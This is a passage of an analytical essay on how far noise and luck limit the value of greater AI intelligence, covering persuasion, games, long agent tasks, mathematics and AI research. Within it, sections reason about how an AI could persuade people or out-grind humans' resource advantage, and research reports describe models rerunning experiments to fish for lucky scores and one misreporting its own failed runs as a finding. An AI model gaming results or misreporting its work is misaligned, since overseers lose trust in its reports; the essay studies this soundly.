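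Anthropic and Andon Labs saw the same kind of failure when they let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. The shop did much better in a later trial with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. Anthropic credited the tools and stricter procedures more than the AI chief executive, which approved most of the generous deals it was supposed to prevent. This gives Barak and Edelman only limited support, because the chief executive was another copy of Claude with much the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised, and a small shop needs little long-term strategy.

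AI has improved a great deal since those trials. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on Barak's blog, describes capabilities as still growing exponentially, on METR's chart of time horizons and in measures such as revenue, and says that AI is starting to speed up its own development. All of this is consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument, because they count writing software as a short-term goal. Even a 27-hour programming task has a result that someone can check at the end.

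They also gave a reason why long-term skill might develop slowly. If a model in training is rewarded only at the end of a task, and any step may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps, much as the chance of a flawless answer falls with its length. This is an obstacle to training rather than a limit set by the world's unpredictability, and the growth of time horizons suggests that developers have found ways to reduce it, at least for tasks with checkable results.

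A better test of the argument would put weaker and stronger models in charge of identical firms in a simulated market and vary the amount of chance. If their profits became nearly equal as the market grew noisier or the strategies grew longer, that would support Barak and Edelman. They also asked for research on how noise affects the performance of simple and complex models.

### Persuasion

An AI might also want to influence people without being able to predict them. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain may make manipulation harder. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If brains amplify tiny uncertainties into different decisions, even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a person would respond in some situations, and it would struggle to control that person precisely for long. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows how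 much of the brain's activity is chaotic or how much this affects behaviour.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation. They say it is of limited use to an adult trying to persuade a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. But people do get bones from dogs, usually by offering something the dog prefers, and they are much better at it than other dogs are.

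Persuasion rarely requires precise control. A salesperson watches the customer's face, hears the objections and changes the pitch, without predicting what the customer's neurons will do. A conversation provides feedback every few seconds, so the salesperson can correct mistakes along the way instead of having to predict the whole exchange at the start. An advertiser needs to know only that an ad will lead more people to buy, not which people.

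Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive GPT-4 is by having 900 people debate either it or another person. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. This is a clear advantage, but it is far from control over anyone's opinions.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested short persuasive messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people and found that the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Once a model could write coherently and stay on the subject, extra size made no clear difference. This looks like the diminishing returns that Barak and Edelman expected.

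But a second study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, found that other changes mattered more than size. In this study, the models held conversations instead of writing single messages. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked mainly by getting the models to present more information, and they also made the models' claims less accurate. Developers could therefore make large gains in persuasion without making models larger, so the small benefit from size was not a ceiling. Both studies measured political opinions after brief contact with models that newer ones have since overtaken. They didn't test whether an AI could win someone's trust over months, or get them to do something that would get them fired.

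An AI that needs help from somebody, but not from anyone in particular, can also make up for unpredictability by asking many people. If each person has a 0.5% chance of agreeing to a request, asking 1,000 people gives a 99% chance that at least one will agree, and the AI doesn't have to know who it will be. This works only if refusals do the AI little harm, and it fails if someone who refuses raises the alarm. Defenders can also change the task. If a bank requires two particular employees to approve every large transfer, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being fooled, an attacker succeeds on average only once in 40,000 attempts.

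## What a small advantage is worth when luck matters

Repeated attempts can make an unlikely success probable. They also reward skill, because luck tends to cancel out over many attempts while an advantage adds up. Suppose one player wins 55% of games against another, and the results of different games are independent. A single game says little about who is better, but a long match usually settles it:

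| Games in the match | Chance that a 55% player wins it | Chance that a 51% player wins it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% |
| 11 | 63% | 53% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 74% |

A player who wins a fraction ½ + ε of games on average has an expected lead of 2εn games after n games, while chance typically moves the lead by about √n games either way. For a player who wins 55% of the time, the expected lead after 100 games is 10 games, and the typical swing from chance is also 10. After 10,000 games, the expected lead is 1,000 and the typical swing is only 100. The expected lead equals the typical swing after 1/(4ε²) games, which is 100 for this player and 2,500 for one who wins 51% of the time. Halving an advantage therefore quadruples the number of games needed for the expected lead to match the typical swing.

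Like insurance, this works only if the luck in different attempts is mostly independent.

### Chess and its draws

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen uses chess to argue that small advantages can become crushing ones. The standard rating formula gives Komodo, probably the best chess program in 2016, an expected score of 0.94 per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Branwen treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

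An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. Komodo could score 0.94 by winning 94% of games and losing 6%, or by winning 88% and drawing 12%. In the second case, it fails to win a five-game match only if all five games are draws, which happens about once in 40,000 matches. Correcting for draws therefore lowers Komodo's chance of winning a single game but raises its already high chance of winning the match.

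Draws matter more between players of similar strength. According to *Ludometrics* (2018), 44.1% of about 65,000 games between top chess players ended in draws. If two players draw that often and one has an expected score of 0.55, that player wins 33% of games and loses 23%. Over 101 games, the better player wins the match outright about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the same expected score without draws, because a draw gives each side half a point and leaves less to chance.

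*Ludometrics* also estimates that chess has more luck than Go among professionals. Neither game has any random events, so "luck" here means any variation in results that differences in skill don't explain, including the effect of players' good and bad days. A perfect player would have no bad days and could never lose from a position that wasn't already lost.

### Dice and hidden cards

Each roll of the two dice in backgammon adds about 4.3 bits of environmental entropy. The game is useful for studying ceilings because computers play it extremely well and can measure how well people play.

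The leading backgammon program, *eXtreme Gammon*, rates players by how many points they lose, on average, with each decision that isn't obvious. A player who made no errors would be rated 2,240. One at the lower end of the world-champion class, who loses only about 0.005 points per decision, would be rated 2,162.

The online backgammon server FIBS converts a rating gap D into a chance of winning a match to n points with the formula

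1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000)).

For a gap of 78 rating points, this gives the perfect player a 52% chance of winning a match to one point, 57% for a match to 11 and 61% for a match to 25. So a perfect player would still lose about 43% of 11-point matches against a very strong human. More intelligence could not improve on that without influencing the dice or the opponent. But after about 46 matches of that length, the perfect player would have about an 84% chance of being ahead.

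The best programs seem to be close to this ceiling. For example, one improvement to how they account for the match score raised the chance of winning an 11-point match from 50% to only 50.04%. However, eXtreme Gammon's error scale is based on its own analysis, so it can't reveal mistakes that the analysis misses.

When every player is near the ceiling, you can learn almost nothing about skill from results. *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) describes a hypothetical server where only expert programs play each other. Their ratings would all stay near the starting value of 1,500, and any differences in rating would come from chance. The companion post *fibs elo ratings basics* (2015) explains that a rating moves up and down even if a player's skill never changes, because each match result is partly random.

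A single match is weak evidence for the same reason. *Backgammon AI* reproduces an account of the first time a computer beat a world champion at any board or card game. The program BKG 9.8 beat the backgammon champion Luigi Villa 7–1, although a former champion had given it only a 35% to 40% chance beforehand. A weaker player with that chance would win more than one match in three.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) compared large collections of games and found that poker, which adds hidden cards, involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin toss decided three games in four. They also estimated that a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins a single game about 54% of the time in backgammon, 73% in chess and 83% in Go. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, such a player is "75 per cent more likely" to be ahead after about 100 games of poker.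 If this means a 75% chance of being ahead, the player wins only about 53.4% of single games.

These figures depend on who is playing, since any game looks like luck if all the players are equally good. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) instead counts how many levels of skill fit between beginners and the best players, where players at each level reliably do better than those one level below. It gives about 16 levels for chess, 4 for backgammon and only 1 or 2 for poker. Longer matches add levels because a small advantage grows with the square root of the number of games, so a match of 16 backgammon games would have roughly four times as many levels as a single game.

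### Starting with extra stones

Skill doesn't guarantee victory even in games without chance. In Go, a weaker player can receive a handicap of several stones placed on the board before the game starts. With enough of them, an average player beats any opponent, including a superintelligence whose only actions are legal Go moves. The starting position is part of the task, so a handicap that large lowers the ceiling on the stronger player's chance of winning to almost zero.

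Some people therefore expect that humans, who start with nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons, could beat a more intelligent AI. The argument is sound for a single contest with fixed resources, but weaker when the contest has many rounds and the more skilful side can build on its gains. Suppose a player has 10 chips, the opponent has 630, and the player wins 55% of bets. If each bet is for one chip, the player has an 87% chance of eventually winning everything. If the player has to stake all their chips each time, they need six wins in a row, and the chance is only 2.8%.

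So a small advantage in skill can overcome a huge difference in resources if the more skilful side can keep its stakes low. Kelly's gambler stakes only a fraction of the money for much the same reason. The richer side does best to force a decisive contest early, before the small gains add up. People may also give up their advantage in resources, since companies already give AI systems money, computing power and access to their accounts.

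How large an advantage looks also depends on how one measures it. A Go program might be only two or three stones stronger than a professional and yet win nearly every game played without a handicap. Further gains in its intelligence might look small when measured in stones, and they could hardly raise its win rate.

### Long chains of steps

In a match, a player can lose many games and still win. Some tasks instead fail if any one step fails. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps an agent can finish with probability s is then

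H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long (693 steps).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They then tested language models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it saw one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

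Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink, though Sinha and colleagues could compare at most four sizes from one family.

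The formula assumes constant accuracy, but accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but training them to reason before answering did.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 one in about 1,900, so both would look perfect on a test of single additions.

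Newer models still often fail on long chains. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks in which an agent uses real software by typing commands. Most tasks had six segments, each building on the one before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, that difference meant that 47% of Claude's runs succeeded, compared with 16% of GLM's. None of the six models tested passed half of the tasks, though the group didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

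However, a long task can have only a short chain of dependent steps. Huang and colleagues define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in order because the agent has to read one result before choosing what to do next. In four existing collections of computer-generated tasks, they found that 94% of the tasks a model could solve needed at most three turns. The agent could write most of the commands in advance, so a task with hundreds of operations might have only a few points where the agent had to respond to something new.

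Other recent tests show similar losses. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of 77 long tasks, and several weaker models made substantial progress on tasks they failed to finish. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models wrote code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. It lost much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

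### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be the same for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent's half-life were 27 hours, the longest horizon METR has reported for a public model, it would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would divide that length by about ten.

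Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data. The failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and fell faster for people than for AI. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on very short ones, so the task length at which they succeed 99% of the time would probably be even shorter than the model predicts.

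But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't establish that the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 1% risk. The agent finishes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. Its success rate is higher over the second ten steps (75%) than the first, even though the risk within each task is constant, because most of the attempts that get that far are at the easier tasks.

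Zhao also gave two models the same tasks at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists of information in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of this effect. A longer task can therefore be harder from its first step, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

### When some failures are pure chance

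Suppose that 0.5% of steps fail for reasons nobody could foresee, such as a delivery that goes missing. The agent also makes mistakes of its own:

| Agent's own error rate per step | 50% length without chance failures | 50% length with chance failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 115 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 136 |
| 0 | no limit | 138 |

Without chance failures, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long. But if chance causes even one failure in 200 steps, going from one error in 1,000 steps to none adds only 23 steps. The returns to ability shrink as task length approaches a ceiling of 138 steps.

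This ceiling assumes that nobody can repair a failure. If the agent always notices when a step has failed and can retry it once, with an independent 0.5% risk of failure, both attempts fail in only one of every 40,000 steps. The task length that a perfect agent completes half the time then rises from 138 steps to about 27,700. If it notices only 90% of failures, that length is about 1,300 steps with one retry and about 1,400 with unlimited retries. Noticing failures is partly a matter of intelligence, so a better agent could complete much longer tasks even if it couldn't prevent any failures.

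*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that error correction can let an error-prone model complete a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made an error roughly once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, it would normally have almost no chance of finishing.

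Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the present position, the last move and the general strategy. They asked for answers until one had three more votes than any other, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, the chance that it wins a vote by a margin of k is

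1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote in the margin makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the margin only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length.

Voting among copies of a model works when the steps are small, the correct answer is usually the most common one and different copies make different mistakes. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, voting helped only slightly, perhaps because the voters shared a history that contained earlier errors. Voting also can't correct chance failures in the outside world. If a bridge has collapsed since the map was made, every copy will choose the same blocked road.

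Real agents can repair more of their mistakes than they used to. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to mistakes instead of repeating them, but still struggled in settings without clear feedback. The software around a model matters too, because it can save progress, run checks and try again. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say that this software often limits the length of an agent's tasks more than the model does.

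### Which settings allow another try?

A small advantage has time to show in the results when people can make many attempts and most chance failures lose them only a little time or money. A programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version, and a mathematician can check a proof and replace a faulty step. A shop can change its prices every week, and a trader can make thousands of small bets. Many laboratory experiments can also be repeated, though each attempt may take weeks.

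Other decisions can be made only once or a few times. A government can't rerun a failed invasion, a candidate who loses an election may not get another chance, and a company can reverse a merger only at great cost. Someone who releases a dangerous virus can't recall it. A better decision-maker may then do worse than a poor one through bad luck, with few or no later attempts to even out the results.

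Most long projects mix steps that can be undone with steps that can't, and the total number of steps matters less than the number that can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside its own work, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. If each of the 98 actions had a 0.5% risk of a failure that nobody could repair, the task would succeed 61% of the time, compared with 99% if only those two actions carried that risk.

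People can also turn one attempt into many by rehearsing. Engineers test a spacecraft's parts on the ground and simulate its landing thousands of times, although the real craft lands only once. With skill and repetition, they can remove the failures that the simulation includes, but not the ones its designers didn't think of.

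## How much noise limits mathematics, software, AI research and laboratory science

Missing information holds people back least in mathematics, a little more in software, more again in AI research, and most in medicine. A mathematical question contains everything relevant to its answer, and mathematicians can try as many ideas as they like, losing only time when one is wrong. Programming from a complete specification is almost like mathematics. AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but the results are noisy. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents dementia has to wait for healthy people to grow old.

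### Questions that contain their own answers

The answer to a well-posed mathematical question, like the best move in chess, involves no randomness, but finding it may take too much searching. (A few questions can't be settled from the usual axioms, but no observation would settle them either.) So when AI solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, it shows that mathematical ability can exceed the human level.

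In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond can give five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the largest possible number of pairs grows as points are added. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The problem had stayed open for 80 years only because mathematicians lacked the right idea.

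On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of those products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but a classic shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come in versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

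AI also scores close to the maximum on some tests of research-level mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test.

Proofs are useful in software too, because they can show that a program will never fail in a particular way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. People had spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, but that proof covers nearly everything seL4 is supposed to do. The new proofs cover narrower properties, such as that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They still show that AI can supply much of the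 skilled labour that verification requires.

In software, the specification is where information is missing. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Finding out what customers want from a new product is harder, because they may not know until they have tried one. An AI that writes flawless code in an hour may still have to wait weeks for users' reactions.

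Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. An OpenAI system produced a 1,147-page written proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version, as Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026).

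### Do hard problems hold AI back?

Even when a problem has a fixed answer, finding it may take so much calculation that a more intelligent agent gets only slightly further than a less intelligent one. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued this in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, to which Hertling (2014) replied that February in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam's main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet nobody can solve the exact equations for a system with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and even the fastest of these need four times as much calculation for twice as many particles.

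Suppose that designing a mind works the same way, so that twice the intelligence takes four times the effort. Naam calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%. Each improvement factor would be the square root of the one before (1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on), so the total improvement would level off at a doubling.

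The series has this limit only if each AI designs its successor from scratch, in the same time and on the same computers. Giving every generation four times as much computing power would make the limit four times as high. If each generation could also build on its predecessor's design, as engineers do, there would be no limit, although each doubling would take longer than the last. Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that needing more resources for each additional unit of intelligence sets a ceiling only if resources are fixed, and that a capable agent can usually get more.

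Branwen's other objections are about what "hard" means. Computer scientists usually call a problem hard when every known method takes an enormous time to find the exact best answer in the worst case. People rarely need to solve the worst case or find the exact best answer. One famous hard problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The number of possible routes rises extremely fast as the list grows, yet people have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, and a delivery company would gain almost nothing by shortening it further.

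People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can find its way if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, shows what approximation can achieve. Calculating how a protein folds from the physics of its atoms still takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins without that calculation, about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It had learned regularities from roughly 170,000 known shapes, but laboratories had needed decades of experiments to measure those.

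Branwen also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as better chips and more efficient code, so two agents can differ greatly in speed on the same hard problem. How much extra speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If doubling the size takes four times the work, a computer 100 times faster can handle a problem ten times as large. But if each extra item doubles the work, that computer can handle only six or seven more items, and one a million times faster only about 20 more. For problems of this second kind, Naam is right about raw speed, and Branwen's case depends on approximation and on avoiding the worst cases.

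Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a related argument that designing machines is plausibly like playing chess, where extra computing power brings less and less improvement. That may be true, but chess programs still beat every human player, so the rate at which returns diminish doesn't show how much room for improvement remains above human level.

### A barrier that turned out not to exist

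Some expected limits on computers have never been proved. The 3-SAT puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition gives positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that even the best method must take time that grows exponentially with n, and researchers have used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

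OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, using a main algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

The practical effect may be small. Suppose, for example, that a new method needed 2 to the power n/log₂ n steps. That grows more slowly than any exponential, so it would refute the hypothesis. But a puzzle with 1,000 switches would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. However, results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, which weakens the evidence that other problems are hard.

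Branwen had listed this possibility among the ways that AI might get past a supposed barrier. The proof of VP ≠ VNP instead turned a suspected barrier into a proven one. The most famous question of this kind, P versus NP, is still open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A proof that it cannot would limit people and AI alike, but would not show which of them can find better approximations.

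### How many training runs does it take to see an improvement?

AI researchers can't settle most of their questions by reasoning, because nobody can calculate what a new training method will do. They have to train models and compare the results. If they train the same model twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, the two copies will usually get slightly different scores.

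Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and researchers train n models with the old method and n with the new one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ √(2/n).

For a true gain of d to equal two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, n must be

8σ²/d².

If scores typically vary by 2 points, the researchers need these numbers of runs:

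| True gain | Runs of each method | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 128 | 256 |
| 1 point | 32 | 64 |
| 2 points | 8 | 16 |
| 4 points | 2 | 4 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, as with a small advantage in a long match. Even with this many runs, the researchers would miss the gain about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true gain as above it. They would need about 260 runs of each method to detect a 0.5-point gain 80% of the time.

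This takes a lot of compute when progress comes from many small improvements. Ten gains of 0.5 points would add up to 5 points, but testing each one separately would take 2,560 runs. Few laboratories could do that many with large models, so they have to accept weaker evidence, test on small models, or look for larger gains.

Better experimental design can get more evidence from the same computing power. The researchers could test all ten changes together, switching each one on in half of the runs in a balanced pattern. Every run then provides evidence about every change, so 256 runs provide as much evidence as 2,560 runs testing each change separately, provided the changes don't affect each other much. They could also start each pair of runs from the same random seed. If this made three quarters of the variation common to both runs, that shared variation would cancel out of the comparison,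 and detecting a 0.5-point gain would take 32 pairs instead of 128.

Skilled researchers save the most work by choosing what to test. A researcher who can tell in advance which nine in ten ideas will fail needs to run only a tenth of the experiments, though noise still determines how much work it takes to get an answer from each one.

### AI systems that design experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt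 became the standard for comparison.

The score, or multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average covers seven tasks because it refused to do one. An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

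Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only about every 15 months. Both trends can be right because progress is usually slow towards the end of an attempt, so a method with a slightly better final result may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

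The study also gives a rare estimate of environmental entropy in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured each error relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.61. To estimate the unavoidable error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. These runs suggested that even someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would have had an error of about 0.21.

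The models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Much of what today's models can't predict on these tasks is therefore predictable in principle. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. The true floor is probably somewhat higher than 0.21, because the estimate leaves out variation in how the coding agent carries out the same description.

These tasks are unusually favourable to the models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick, low-noise scoring, and research on the largest models needs far more than one chip. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a completely new component, and neither did the human submissions.

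### Mistaking noise for progress

The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so it had no good way to tell a real gain from noise.

Luck can make a useless method look effective. If scores vary by 2 points and someone runs the method ten times, the best run will beat the average by about 3 points. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes models that did something like this. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. When the models struggled, they repeated nearly identical runs until the scores looked better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely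 to fish for better checkpoints".

With those gains excluded, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement when Owen and Bye compared them at similar training times, and Fable 5's achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training also failed to match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

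Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that by November none of six recent models had met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

All of these are failures of skill. Human researchers face the same noise, and they measure it, repeat surprising results and look for faults in their own experiments. The failures show that AI has room to improve at research and are not evidence that it is near a ceiling. They also explain how a model can beat experts on *TasteVal*, which sets a fixed problem with a clear score, and still do badly at research where it has to decide for itself what counts as success.

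Measuring how well models choose problems is harder, because a choice may take years to prove right and experts disagree in the meantime. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with an answer key based on experienced researchers' preferences. It estimated that other researchers would agree with the key 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. Differences in taste partly account for the 77% limit, so a model that scored 80% might only be better at imitating these particular judges.

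*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, instead of asking judges to rate the proposals. The agents matched the broad directions of research but were far worse at anticipating specific approaches. This doesn't show that their ideas were bad, because a proposal that nobody pursued may have been better than the ones researchers chose.

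### Waiting for cells and patients

Experiments on cells and patients take weeks or years, however fast the researcher thinks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed thinking about such delays in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker and the same machines. Amodei asks how much more a project would achieve with more intelligence, and what limits it when more intelligence would help little.

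Amodei lists five limiting factors. Experiments and machines run at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many clever theories. Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict. People impose laws and are slow to change their habits. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. Only missing data and unpredictable systems limit information, while the other three factors can delay an agent that already knows what to do.

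Amodei, whose company sells AI, expects intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, for instance by developing a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals. He guessed that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

A gain of that size would have to come mainly from needing fewer rounds of experiments. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one week of thinking followed by four weeks of waiting for cells to grow, for a total of 50 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly saves only the ten weeks of thinking, so the project still takes 40 weeks. If the AI also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only two rounds, the project takes eight weeks. Better choices can keep shortening the project until only the necessary experiments remain. Running experiments side by side also saves time, unless each one depends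 on the result of the last.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI can reduce the number of attempts needed. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports OpenAI's finding that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 (about 11%) attached to their targets in laboratory tests. If every design had an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. With a success rate of one in 1,000, it would have to test about 2,300 for the same chance. The real success rate probably differs from target to target, so some targets would need many more than 20 attempts.

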